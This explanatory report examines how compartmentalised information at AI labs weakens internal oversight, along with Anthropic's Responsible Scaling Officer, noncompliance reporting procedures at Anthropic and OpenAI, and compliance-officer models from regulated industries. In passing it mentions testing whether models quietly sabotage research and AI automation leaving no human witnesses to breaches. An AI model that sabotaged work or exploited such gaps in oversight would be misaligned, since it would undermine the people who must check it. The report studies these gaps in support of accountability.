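# Compliance officers with access across compartments as designated witnesses at AI labs

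## Why AI companies divide information, and what a designated witness is

Companies that build the most capable AI systems keep secrets from the outside world and, increasingly, from most of their own staff. They do this by dividing information into compartments, each open only to named people. Access is given on a "need to know" basis, which means a person must need the information for a task. Seniority, general clearance or a record of loyalty is not enough. Intelligence agencies and weapons programmes have worked this way for generations.

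Suppose a company discovers a training method that reaches the same performance with half the computing power. Fifteen people know how it works: the researchers who found it, the engineers who run it and two executives. The method has a codeword, and only those fifteen are on its access list. A senior engineer with a pass to every room in the building is not on the list. She may have heard the codeword, but she cannot open the files, and the fifteen may not tell her what they are working on.

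That arrangement makes theft harder. It also means that if the fifteen were doing something the company had promised not to do, she would probably never find out. One proposed remedy is the designated witness, a person with access across compartments and a duty to check and report whether the company keeps its commitments. It is an open question how far a few such people can make up for what everyone else no longer sees, and much depends on details such as who appoints them and which files they can open.

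### What the secrecy protects

The best-known target for theft at an AI company is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. A thief who copies them has a working model at once. Training methods are valuable too. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, points out that a thief with the necessary chips and engineers can apply a stolen method to one model after another.

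A lab can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but training methods are harder to confine because they exist as code, internal documents and knowledge in developers' heads. Some of the most valuable methods can also be described briefly. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

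Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker might obtain a method. The twenty experts they consulted worried most about routes that involve employees, who might say too much at a conference, take a bribe, give in to extortion, or have applied for the job as a plant. These are expert judgements rather than a count of actual thefts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. If an employee can reveal a method in one conversation, the company's main way to protect it is to limit how many people know it.

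Dividing information matters more as a company grows. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the contributors whom developers credited in their own papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies have different criteria for whom to credit, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but each model had hundreds of contributors or more. A company with a thousand people working on one model can't let everyone read everything and still have a fair idea of who leaked information, as a start-up of thirty can.

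OpenAI responded with what insiders call "information tenting". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, citing the *Financial Times*, staff can open only projects they have specific clearance for. While OpenAI was developing o1, an early reasoning model codenamed Strawberry, the people working on it could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

### How high the walls go

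A company can divide information loosely or strictly. RAND describes five security levels, each designed to stop a stronger attacker. In its example, a researcher on an imaginary company's data team needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on the choice of data. She gets less of this information as the security level rises.

| Level | Attacker | How the company divides information | What the data researcher gets |
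|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No compartments; any logged-in employee can open any team's files | The full recipe |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | Managers share by need to know, as a matter of custom | A summary from the other team's lead |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, disgruntled insiders | Codewords, lists of names, a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, logged transfers | A sanitised summary, whose transfer sets off an alert |
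| 4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two people approve a transfer | A sanitised summary with a hidden mark that traces back to her |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | Separate buildings; nobody holds access to two top compartments at once | A summary on hand-carried media, from people whose names she does not know |

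Levels 1 and 2 place little burden on the organisation. At level 3, staff begin to notice the constraints. Levels 4 and 5 change how the whole organisation works. Researchers need approval to travel, remote work is restricted and then stops, and people who need to combine ideas from several areas, as AI researchers often do, can no longer have access to several at once. RAND's experts largely agreed on how burdensome these measures would be, but disagreed sharply over whether the protection was worth it.

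OpenAI's staff have experienced a milder form of this. SiliconANGLE (2025), also drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that the tents made work across teams harder and slowed development. One insider recalled a period when "you either had everything or nothing", before managers learned to grant access piece by piece.

Dividing information slows work and makes collaboration harder. It also weakens oversight, which a security framework has little reason to address. RAND's level 2 includes a protected channel for staff to report security concerns, and at level 4 independent assessors probe each compartment. But the assessors' job is to test whether the compartments are secure, and it doesn't include checking whether the work inside them respects the company's promises.

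Level 5 bans staff from having access to more than one top compartment. Read literally, this would rule out a designated witness. A company could write an exception, but the witness would then be a valuable recruit for foreign intelligence services.

### What outsiders lose when staff see less

AI companies make promises about risky work in their published safety policies, and they may come to make such promises to one another. A company might promise not to train a certain kind of system, for example, or not to use a new model for research until it has passed certain tests. Rivals and governments will want to know whether companies keep these promises. Large training runs leave some physical evidence, since big data centres are hard to hide, but research leaves far less. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that research needs relatively few chips, and suggests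 ways to detect it, including secure channels for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers.

So outsiders rely on people for evidence instead. Baker and colleagues, who write about treaties between states, base part of their scheme on how hard it is for large groups to collude without a leak. They also work out who would know about each kind of breach. A secret data centre involves builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers, accountants and lawyers. A false statement about how a company trained a declared model involves mainly the researchers who worked on it, the officials who ordered the deception and anyone who rigged the technical checks. Compartments therefore weaken outsiders' evidence most for promises about research, where the physical evidence is already weakest.

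Past whistleblowing cases suggest the same. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) looked at cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault, and at least 90% knew the general scope of the wrongdoing. For example, they knew that mass fraud was happening, but not necessarily the exact sum. Compartments hide that scope from employees. However, the sample is small, leans towards famous cases and includes only people who came forward. It leaves out employees who noticed one odd fragment and let it go, so the figure can't show how often a fragment is enough to make someone come forward.

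At the company with the secret method, an engineer outside the fifteen may run a job for them and find it strange. She can report only that it seemed strange, because she doesn't know the method and isn't allowed to ask about it. A colleague who noticed something else strange last month is in the same position. Even without strict compartments, employees of AI companies do not have access to all the private information that bears on risk, as Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* observes.

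Dividing information also makes the absence of complaints weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. If four hundred people could have seen a breach and none has complained, an outsider has some reason to think there was none, but much less reason if only fifteen could have seen it and management chose all fifteen. Baker and colleagues concede that their own scheme has this weakness, since a violator might involve only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group, and with enough compartmentalisation and loyalty all the accomplices might lie. They add that automation could further reduce the number of people who might see a breach, because no human colleague is watching when an AI system performs a task.

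### Few who must look, or many who might notice

Broad visibility means that many ordinary employees can see enough to notice a breach, though none of them has the job of looking for one. It offers protection because many people might notice, and management cannot predict or choose in advance who will. The drawback is that any of these employees could also leak the method.

A designated witness is one of the very few people allowed to see a company's secrets, and has a duty to examine them. Both the access and the duty matter. A chief executive can usually open any file but has no duty to report the company's failings, while a compliance officer may have that duty but see only what managers send. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who receives staff reports that the company may have broken its own safety policy, comes close to the role. The choice between only restricting information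 and also appointing a witness is a practical one. In July 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people who read its full Risk Reports, the company's periodic accounts of the dangers of its models.

The closest existing design for designated witnesses comes from work on treaties. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a hypothetical scheme in which a state designates a group of people and guarantees that they know the facts relevant to compliance. Each member travels regularly, and separately, to a neutral facility, where they can report a violation without fear of reprisal. The paper warns that the state could defeat the scheme by hiding the forbidden work from the group, filling the group with loyalists, or threatening members and their families in private. It concludes that such programmes can help in fairly open settings, such as academic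 research in open societies, and assumes that they will not work for militaries or secret government projects.

An AI company falls somewhere between those extremes. It cannot imprison anyone, but it decides whom to hire, what to pay them and which meetings they hear about.

### What a witness must be able to do

A witness is useful only if they see the evidence, understand it, judge it freely, tell someone who can act, and are believed. The following sections cover these five conditions in order.

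A company can give a witness access to every compartment on its register, but it will struggle to show the witness that the register is complete. Harack and colleagues call this an asymmetric burden of proof, because an organisation can credibly describe what a known team does but can hardly demonstrate that no other team exists.

The witness must also understand the material. A training pipeline can contain tens of thousands of lines of code, and the witness must decide whether a two-sentence promise covers what it does. A witness who relies on a summary from the fifteen is no better off than the data researcher in RAND's example, who learns only what the compartment's owners decided to write down.

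A witness's freedom to judge depends partly on courage and partly on employment terms. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's cases suffered retaliation, and a designated witness cannot be anonymous, because everyone at the company knows who they are. The pressure can also be friendly. A witness who has spent two years in meetings with the fifteen may come to find their reasons persuasive.

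Someone who reaches a sound judgement still needs to report it to a person with the power to act on it. Half of the whistleblowers in the same sample first went to someone inside the organisation, but by their last report, more than 80% had gone outside. This shift suggests that internal reports often led nowhere, though a sample of public cases will overstate how often, because problems that companies fix quietly seldom become famous scandals. A reporting line that ends with the chief executive is useless if the chief executive ordered the breach.

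Being believed may be the hardest part. The evidence is secret, so a rival company cannot check it and must rely on the word of someone the other company pays. More detail would make that person's account more convincing, but it would also reveal what the compartment protects. Harack and colleagues therefore consider an extreme case in which each person reports a single bit, yes or no, and the facility pools the answers before anyone reads the result. A spy could learn almost nothing from such a report. How much a rival could learn depends on how much it already knows about who picked the people answering, what they could see, and what would have happened to them if they had said no.

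## The Responsible Scaling Officer and similar posts at AI companies

In 2023, Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). The promise was in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that later versions kept the post.

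The RSO has considerable power, mostly over what the company does next. The RSO has a smaller role in checking whether the company did what it promised than the title suggests.

### The six duties

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, makes the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) responsible for implementing the policy and lists six duties. The list is open-ended, so Anthropic can add others.

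| Duty | Kind of work | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Propose changes to the policy | Deciding | The chief executive proposes them too; the board approves, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Approve decisions to develop or release models, based on risk assessments | Deciding | The chief executive, where a Risk Report is involved |
| Review major contracts for consistency with the policy | Checking | Nobody named |
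| Oversee implementation, including whether it has enough resources | Managing | Nobody named |
| Receive and address reports that the company may have broken the policy | Checking | Other recipients, including an executive who does not report to the RSO |
| Rule on what the policy means and how it applies | Deciding | Nobody named |

Approvals are the RSO's most important duty. Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The chief executive and the RSO receive the report and the criticism, and decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether any training or release plans that depend on it can go ahead. They then send the report, the criticism and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

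So the board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the chief executive and the RSO have made it. They must approve the report themselves only when the case for going ahead rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models pose anyway.

The RSO's duty to interpret the policy matters a great deal for a witness, because the person who would report a breach also rules on what counts as one. Suppose Anthropic has promised not to use a new model for research until the model has passed certain tests, and the fifteen people in a closed compartment use it to sort training data. The RSO decides whether that is research, and if the RSO rules that it isn't, there is no breach to report. Somebody has to settle such questions, since a company can't call a board meeting for each one.

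The RSO's main checking duty is receiving reports of noncompliance, which usually depends on an employee noticing something and reporting it. Anthropic then has to investigate. The next section describes the procedure, which is fairly detailed. But if only fifteen people know about the data sorting and all fifteen think it is fine, the RSO gets no report, because the compartment hides the work from anyone else who might object.

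### What the officer can see

Version 3.4 doesn't give the RSO the right to enter a compartment, or require a team to tell the RSO that one exists. Anthropic may well have internal rules on this, and an executive who approves model releases presumably sees a great deal. But access by custom or seniority is weaker than access by right, because a colleague can refuse it without breaking any published commitment and outsiders can't count on it.

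The RSO sees the full Risk Reports because the RSO must approve them. Until July 2026, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance saw them too. Version 3.4 lowered the requirement to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic said that some information might be important for judging risk but also sensitive enough to need tighter compartments, especially as the company grew. Palazzolo (2026) put the workforce at around 3,000 in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023. Two hundred people would be about 7% of the May 2026 workforce.

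Two hundred readers is still a lot, and some of them will know whether a given paragraph is true. But a Risk Report contains only what its drafters knew and chose to include. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report, the company disclosed that August an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Nobody had noticed the gap earlier, though it must have opened by September 2025, well before the first Risk Report came out in February 2026. There is no sign that anyone hid it. The RSO, like everyone else, seems to have relied on people who did not know about it.

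Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) let the RSO order a full assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities at their own discretion, even if the model fell short of the usual triggers for one. This gave the officer one useful way to go beyond other people's summaries. The 2026 rewrite dropped the two-stage testing procedure that included this power, and version 3.4 lists no replacement. The RSO can still withhold approval until the evidence improves, which gives them strong leverage before a launch but is much less useful for finding out what a research team did months earlier.

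Anthropic also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and have AI systems search them for problems, including worrying behaviour by staff. Version 3.4 does not specify who may read these logs, but an RSO with unrestricted access to them would be far closer to a designated witness.

### Who has held the post

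Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and then its chief technology officer, was the RSO for the policy's first year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024 (Anthropic, *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). The company also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams that carry out the policy. Version 3.4 of the policy does not name the RSO, so it does not show whether Kaplan still held the post in July 2026.

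Both men took on the role alongside a senior technical job. A chief science officer can understand a training pipeline without having it explained, and colleagues would find it awkward to shut a co-founder out of a meeting. A hired compliance manager might have neither advantage. But both men's main work is to build the models, and they helped create the company whose conduct they are judging.

One early critic, writing in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that the 2024 version no longer tied safety measures to the results of tests fixed in advance. The critic wrote that whether the measures applied now depended "on the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic defended the change by saying that fixed tests can miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests change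 often. Both points are reasonable, but discretion makes the policy more dependent on the people who exercise it.

### Who checks the officer

Anthropic has several checks on its Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on noncompliance reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) gets regular briefings on training, tests and risks. A change in April 2026 lets the LTBT request an outside review of a Risk Report and requires it to approve the reviewers.

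The trust's strongest power is over the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. In principle, trustees who lost faith in an RSO could replace the directors who tolerated that officer.

According to the same filing, a company formed by the seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, though not on the directors whom the trust elects. Kaplan, as a co-founder, would be one of the company's members. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, an RSO who is also a founder belongs to a group that can help overrule the trust meant to restrain them.

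Anthropic also reviews its own implementation of the policy regularly, and about once a year it commissions a third party to do so. The outside review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. Anthropic does not commit in the policy to publishing the findings.

The company did publish a review of its first year. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls:

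- It finished a set of tests three days late.
- It replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability.
- Tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. Admitting a three-day delay is a good sign, since a company intent on concealment would be unlikely to disclose one. But for three of the four, the remedy included changing or clarifying the policy. That may have been sensible each time, but it also shows how someone with the power to propose new rules can treat a breach as a problem with the policy's wording.

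The RSO's duties come from the RSP, which is a voluntary document. Anthropic (2026) explains on its transparency page that it has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

### The nearest posts elsewhere

Other developers mostly give this work to committees. They revise their frameworks often, so the dates below matter.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advising from deciding. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders examines the evidence about a model and recommends safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. A board committee can also demand information from management. This arrangement is cleaner than Anthropic's because the group can record that it advised against a launch it had no power to stop. But the group works mainly from evidence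 that other teams prepare.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on internal councils. When a model reaches a warning level, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review the response plan. That council also periodically reviews how the company is implementing the framework. This duty doesn't depend on a complaint, but the framework sets out no right to inspect a team's files.

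Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team considers the remaining risk and then approves a release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, xAI planned to assign each major danger a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it. Both arrangements make it clearer who is accountable, but neither gives anyone the job of checking on the people in charge.

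### What outside commitments ask for

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to describing a witness. Companies can sign it to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

The safety chapter divides responsibility for severe risks into four parts. A board committee or another independent body is responsible for oversight, while the executives who run research and products have ownership. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. Assurance means telling the board or independent body whether the company's processes are adequate, and the code suggests assigning this to a head of internal audit.

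A company can organise itself differently, but the code presumes compliance if it follows this model. The model includes a rule that the executive responsible for monitoring must not also run research or product development, so a chief science officer would be hard to fit into that role. Anthropic could treat its RSO as an owner of risk and give monitoring to someone else, which would satisfy the rule but leave the RSO further from being a witness.

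Under the code, companies should also give people in these roles suitable resources, including access to information. That is more than the RSO gets under version 3.4, but it is not a right to open every compartment, because the company decides how much access is suitable.

Seven AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 of its policy that the policy helps satisfy these commitments. The companies agreed to internal and external testing of their models before release, but they did not commit to appointing anyone to check that they keep their word.

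### Which of these could serve as a witness

None of the company posts combines, in writing, access across compartments with a duty to look for breaches and report them.

| Post | Duty to look without a complaint | Written access to every compartment | Also decides on models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSO | Partly, through contracts and oversight | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Partly, through reviews of evidence | No | No, it recommends |
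| Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council | Yes, periodically | No | It reviews response plans |
| Meta's leadership team | No | No | Yes |
| xAI's risk owners | No | No | They manage the risk |
| The EU code's assurance role | Yes | No, but suitable access to information | No |

The EU code's assurance role is the best starting point for a designated witness, because its holder reports to the board and doesn't have to defend a launch. A company that signed the code could make its head of internal audit a designated witness by giving that person the right to enter any compartment and the duty to check specific promises.

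Anthropic's RSO would need a larger change. Access to every file would help, but the RSO would still both approve the releases and interpret the promises. Anthropic could keep the RSO as the decision-maker and appoint a separate witness whose work includes checking the RSO. If the RSO ruled that sorting training data was not research, the witness could examine what the fifteen had done and tell the board that the ruling was wrong.

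## How Anthropic handles a report of noncompliance

Without such a witness, Anthropic depends on ordinary staff to notice a breach and report it. The reporting procedure is in a separate policy, the RSP Noncompliance Reporting and Anti-Retaliation Policy, which Anthropic first published in December 2025. Anthropic released a revised version to staff in February 2026 and published it in March. The revision added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally about a possible violation.

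The invented case below follows one report through the revised procedure. An engineer in one compartment suspects that colleagues in another have skipped a required test.

### A test that left no trace

Suppose Anthropic states in its latest Risk Report that before any new model does research unsupervised, specialists test whether it would quietly sabotage the work. The engineer runs the scheduling system for the company's computers. Her logs show that a new model, which she knows only by its codename, has been running experiments since Monday. The sabotage test normally leaves a recognisable set of jobs in those logs, but she can't find them. The model belongs to another compartment, and she isn't on its access list.

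She could easily be wrong. The team may have run the test on other machines or replaced it with a better one. Even if nobody ran it, Anthropic may not have broken its policy. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the company to depart from the safeguards in a Risk Report as long as it tracks any noteworthy departure and reports it, generally in the next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months. A skipped test could therefore comply with the policy at first and become a breach months later, when the next report fails to mention it.

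Under the February policy, she can first ask informally whether what she has seen might be a violation, without triggering an investigation. That suits someone with one odd fragment, who might learn the same afternoon that the test has moved to other machines. But a real problem could be missed, because the person she asks may not be on the access list either and may simply repeat what the model's team told them. The enquiry presumably also stays out of the board's quarterly updates, which cover formal reports.

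### Filing the report

If the answer is vague and she decides to file a formal report, she can send an email or use an anonymous hotline. Under the December version of the policy, anonymous reports went through a tool called NAVEX, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports insiders at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies on their safety practices, gave Anthropic full marks for letting investigators and an anonymous reporter exchange messages. An investigator can therefore ask her questions without learning who she is.

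Anthropic tells people who report noncompliance to leave out sensitive technical details. This is reasonable, since the first people to read the report may have no access to the compartment. But the person reporting can then write little more than that a new model began unsupervised research on Monday and that she has seen no sign of the sabotage test. She probably can't attach her logs, because they show how much computing power the model uses.

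Compartments also weaken her anonymity. If only six people can read the scheduling logs, anyone who sees the report can guess that one of those six wrote it. She could hide her access by being vaguer about what she saw, but then the report would be even easier to dismiss.

### Who receives it

Anthropic's Integrity and Compliance team reads the report first. It then refers the matter to the RSO or another named leader.

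Anthropic has changed how it handles complaints about the RSO. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, mentioned only the RSO as a recipient of anonymous reports. Under the December 2025 noncompliance policy, reports still went to the RSO, whom AIWI identified as Jared Kaplan, but complaints about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 requires that at least one board member receive such complaints. The board requirement probably dates from the February 2026 rewrite, since Anthropic's list of later changes doesn't mention it.

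| Document | Ordinary report | Report about the RSO |
|---|---|---|
| Version 2.2 of the RSP, May 2025 | RSO | No other recipient named |
| Noncompliance policy, December 2025 | RSO | President |
| Version 3.4 of the RSP, July 2026 | A choice, including the RSO and an executive who does not report to the RSO | At least one board member among the recipients |

The latest rule, in version 3.4, is an improvement because directors can overrule management, including a president. But it doesn't require the board member to be independent, so an executive with a seat on the board would satisfy it. It also covers only complaints about the RSO. The chief executive approves Risk Reports jointly with the RSO, but a complaint about the chief executive has no guaranteed route to a director.

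Compartments also keep the engineer from knowing who decided to go ahead without the test. If it was the RSO, her report is about the RSO's conduct and should go to a director. But she can only describe a missing test, and the compliance team may know no more than she does. The RSO could then receive a report about their own decision, even though everyone had followed the rules.

Anthropic could fix this with little effort. Before referring a report, the compliance team could check who approved the work. If the RSO did, the report would go straight to a director. The RSO's duties include approving decisions about models, so many of the most serious reports would go to a director.

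### What the investigator needs to see

Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, take proportionate corrective action if the report proves correct, and document the report and the findings. To settle this case, the investigator needs three things from inside the compartment: the test records, the date the model started work, and an interview with whoever made the decision.

Version 3.4 gives investigators no more right to enter a compartment than it gives the RSO. An investigator from the compliance team might have to ask for access, and if the person who grants it leads the team under investigation, that team learns about the inquiry before it begins. An investigator without access has to rely on the team's own summary, which the noncompliance report was meant to avoid.

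If the team says it ran a different test that covers the same danger, judging that claim takes technical skill as well as access. The people best able to judge it may be the model's own developers, or colleagues who would need access themselves. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's policy full marks for the independence, expertise and resources of its investigators, but it based the grade on documents, and nobody outside the company has published an account of how an investigation went.

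The engineer may learn very little about the outcome of her report. The Future of Life Institute gave the policy no marks for acknowledging a report within seven days, for reporting back within three months, or for a right of appeal, though California's SB 53 separately requires monthly updates on the reports it covers. Even a conscientious investigator might be able to tell her only that there was no breach, because the explanation is in a compartment she can't access, and she would find it hard to distinguish that answer from a dismissal.

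The person who reported the skipped test can check whether she was right only by reading Anthropic's next Risk Report. Anthropic must cover in these reports any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and must describe noteworthy departures from its earlier safeguards. If the report mentions the skipped test, she will know she was right. If that passage is redacted in her copy, she will have to rely on one of the 200 or more colleagues with the full version to know enough to object.

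### What reaches the board

Anthropic's quarterly updates to the board cover even reports it could not substantiate. This is one of the procedure's better features, because a director who reads that the company dismissed a complaint about a closed compartment can ask what the investigator saw there. However, the director has to think of asking, and version 3.4 does not specify how much detail the updates contain.

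Anthropic promises to tell the board promptly if it decides that a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk. It may also tell the public, but doesn't have to.

How soon the board hears about a lapse depends partly on what counts as material. Suppose the team runs the sabotage test three weeks late, and the model passes. The engineer was right, but the company could argue that no material risk existed, and the board would then hear about it only in the next quarterly update. That would be a poor way to judge the lapse, because the model worked unsupervised for three weeks before anyone knew whether that was safe, and a model might fail the next late test.

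### What outside reviewers thought

AIWI welcomed the December version but called it partial, because it covered only breaches of the RSP. Anthropic said other policies, which it had not published, dealt with other misconduct. AIWI also wanted to know which outside research partners could use the channel, and what legal basis Anthropic had for describing internal complaints as protected from retaliation.

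It was more impressed by Anthropic's promise to monitor compliance with the policy through internal and external reviews, which it described as a first for a frontier AI company. It next wanted "Level 2" transparency, meaning published figures on how staff use the channel and what happens to their reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written just before Anthropic published the policy, reported the same request from AIWI's founder, Karl Koch. The article, by a journalist who has worked extensively with whistleblowers, added that almost all of them had tried an official channel before they approached the media or legislators.

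Anthropic's February revision addressed some of this by adding channels and the informal route. The policy still concerns the RSP, and the figures are still missing. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero on every system governance item, including measuring results, training staff and outside certification of the system. OpenAI and Google also scored zero on all of them.

Anthropic's average over the 29 items was 5.7 out of 10, against 5.6 for Google and 5.4 for OpenAI. These differences are too small to mean much. Google hasn't published a full policy, and much of its score is based on its own answers to a survey. Some of the individual marks are also doubtful. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI's policy describes it.

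AIWI also warns anyone in the engineer's position that 95% of the retaliation cases the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented involved people who had first complained internally. This doesn't mean that 95% of internal complainants suffer retaliation. A high figure is expected, because employers generally have to know about a complaint before they can retaliate. Still, the figure explains why AIWI advises staff to see a lawyer before they raise anything serious.

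### The same report at OpenAI

OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after a public row over restrictive agreements with staff. Transformer found that the policy was general and had few specific guarantees, and objected that reports went through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. In January 2026, OpenAI replaced it with a much longer Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026). The compliance team now manages the anonymous Integrity Line hotline and oversees the review of reports.

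OpenAI's new policy separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns", and the engineer's report could fall under either. The policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, as an AI safety concern, while an intentional violation of OpenAI's policies on developing or testing AI is misconduct. So the category depends on whether somebody skipped the test on purpose, which an engineer outside the compartment can't know.

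OpenAI handles a report differently depending on whether it is categorized as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. For an AI safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and may take the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a board committee. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review and says it is "not considered a formal investigation".

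The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making or have made a decision with enough information. That is sensible for a disagreement about how much testing a model needs, but much less useful for judging whether the company kept a promise. If senior leaders knew all the facts and decided to skip a required test, the reviewers could conclude that the right people had made the decision. Anthropic's procedure is better in such cases because its investigators must determine whether the company complied with its policy.

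The engineer also could not look for better evidence. OpenAI's examples of misconduct include improper system access and bypassing access controls, so if she opened the other team's files to confirm her suspicion, she could herself become the subject of a formal investigation.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new version the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. OpenAI had fully or partly addressed eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations, although it told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still found no appeals process, no reporting on how well the system works, no clear evidence that the compliance team is independent of executives, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute, however, gave OpenAI ten out of ten on that last point.

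OpenAI said in its answers to the institute's survey that its whistleblowing staff can open investigations themselves, even into senior management, and can hire outside experts without approval. If that works in practice, it addresses part of AIWI's objection, though it would be more reassuring if it were written in the policy that employees read.

### What is known about real reports

Anthropic has not published how many noncompliance reports it receives, how many prove correct or what it does about them. According to AIWI, Anthropic informally gave some information about use of the channel to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, during a review of the RSP. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence for its AI Safety Index until 3 June 2026 and found no publicly reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents at Anthropic since the index's summer 2025 edition.

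That silence may mean that staff raise problems and the company fixes them, that staff don't trust the channel, or that compartments keep them from seeing anything worth reporting. No reporting procedure could have exposed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's weapons classifiers until somebody noticed it.

The best evidence about actual breaches is still the four lapses Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, including the tests it finished three days late. All four concerned evaluations, as the engineer's report does. Anthropic found them by reviewing its own record when it rewrote the policy, and its account doesn't mention a report from staff. Anthropic concluded that it needed a better process for tracking compliance.

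For one of the four lapses, an internal report on the model's capabilities had already recorded that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anyone who read that report and knew the policy well could have spotted the lapse and raised it without opening the evaluation team's files. This is less likely to happen when fewer people receive such reports.

Anthropic could publish the number of reports it receives each year and the share that proved correct without revealing anything about its training methods. If there were only two or three reports in a year, colleagues might guess who had made them, but the company could combine several years' figures or give a range.

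## What regulated industries give their compliance officers

Anthropic created the post of RSO in a policy it wrote itself, and it can change the terms of the post the same way. For investment funds, banks, swap dealers, nuclear plants and companies that handle personal data, regulators have set some of what an organisation must give the people who check whether it follows its rules. In finance, the usual title is chief compliance officer (CCO). The title alone gives an officer little protection, which comes from specific clauses about who can appoint and dismiss them, which files they can open and who hears what they find.

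### Investment funds: an officer who answers to the board

The rule for American investment funds followed a scandal. In 2003, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and state authorities found that fund managers had let some investors trade at the expense of the fund's other investors. One abuse was market timing, or rapid short-term trading, which can exploit outdated prices. Another was late trading, in which an investor buys at a price the fund has already fixed for the day.

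The SEC's *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, which introduced Rule 38a-1, describes cases in which compliance staff raised concerns about market timing but executives let it continue because the investors involved brought the firm other business. The staff may have had no access to the fund's directors, or may have felt unable to approach them after their own managers overruled them.

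A fund typically has no employees. An outside company, called the adviser, runs it, and the fund's directors are supposed to look after the shareholders. The SEC's *§ 270.38a–1* (2016), known as Rule 38a-1, requires the board to approve the CCO's appointment, pay and any removal. Each of these decisions also needs approval from a majority of the independent directors.

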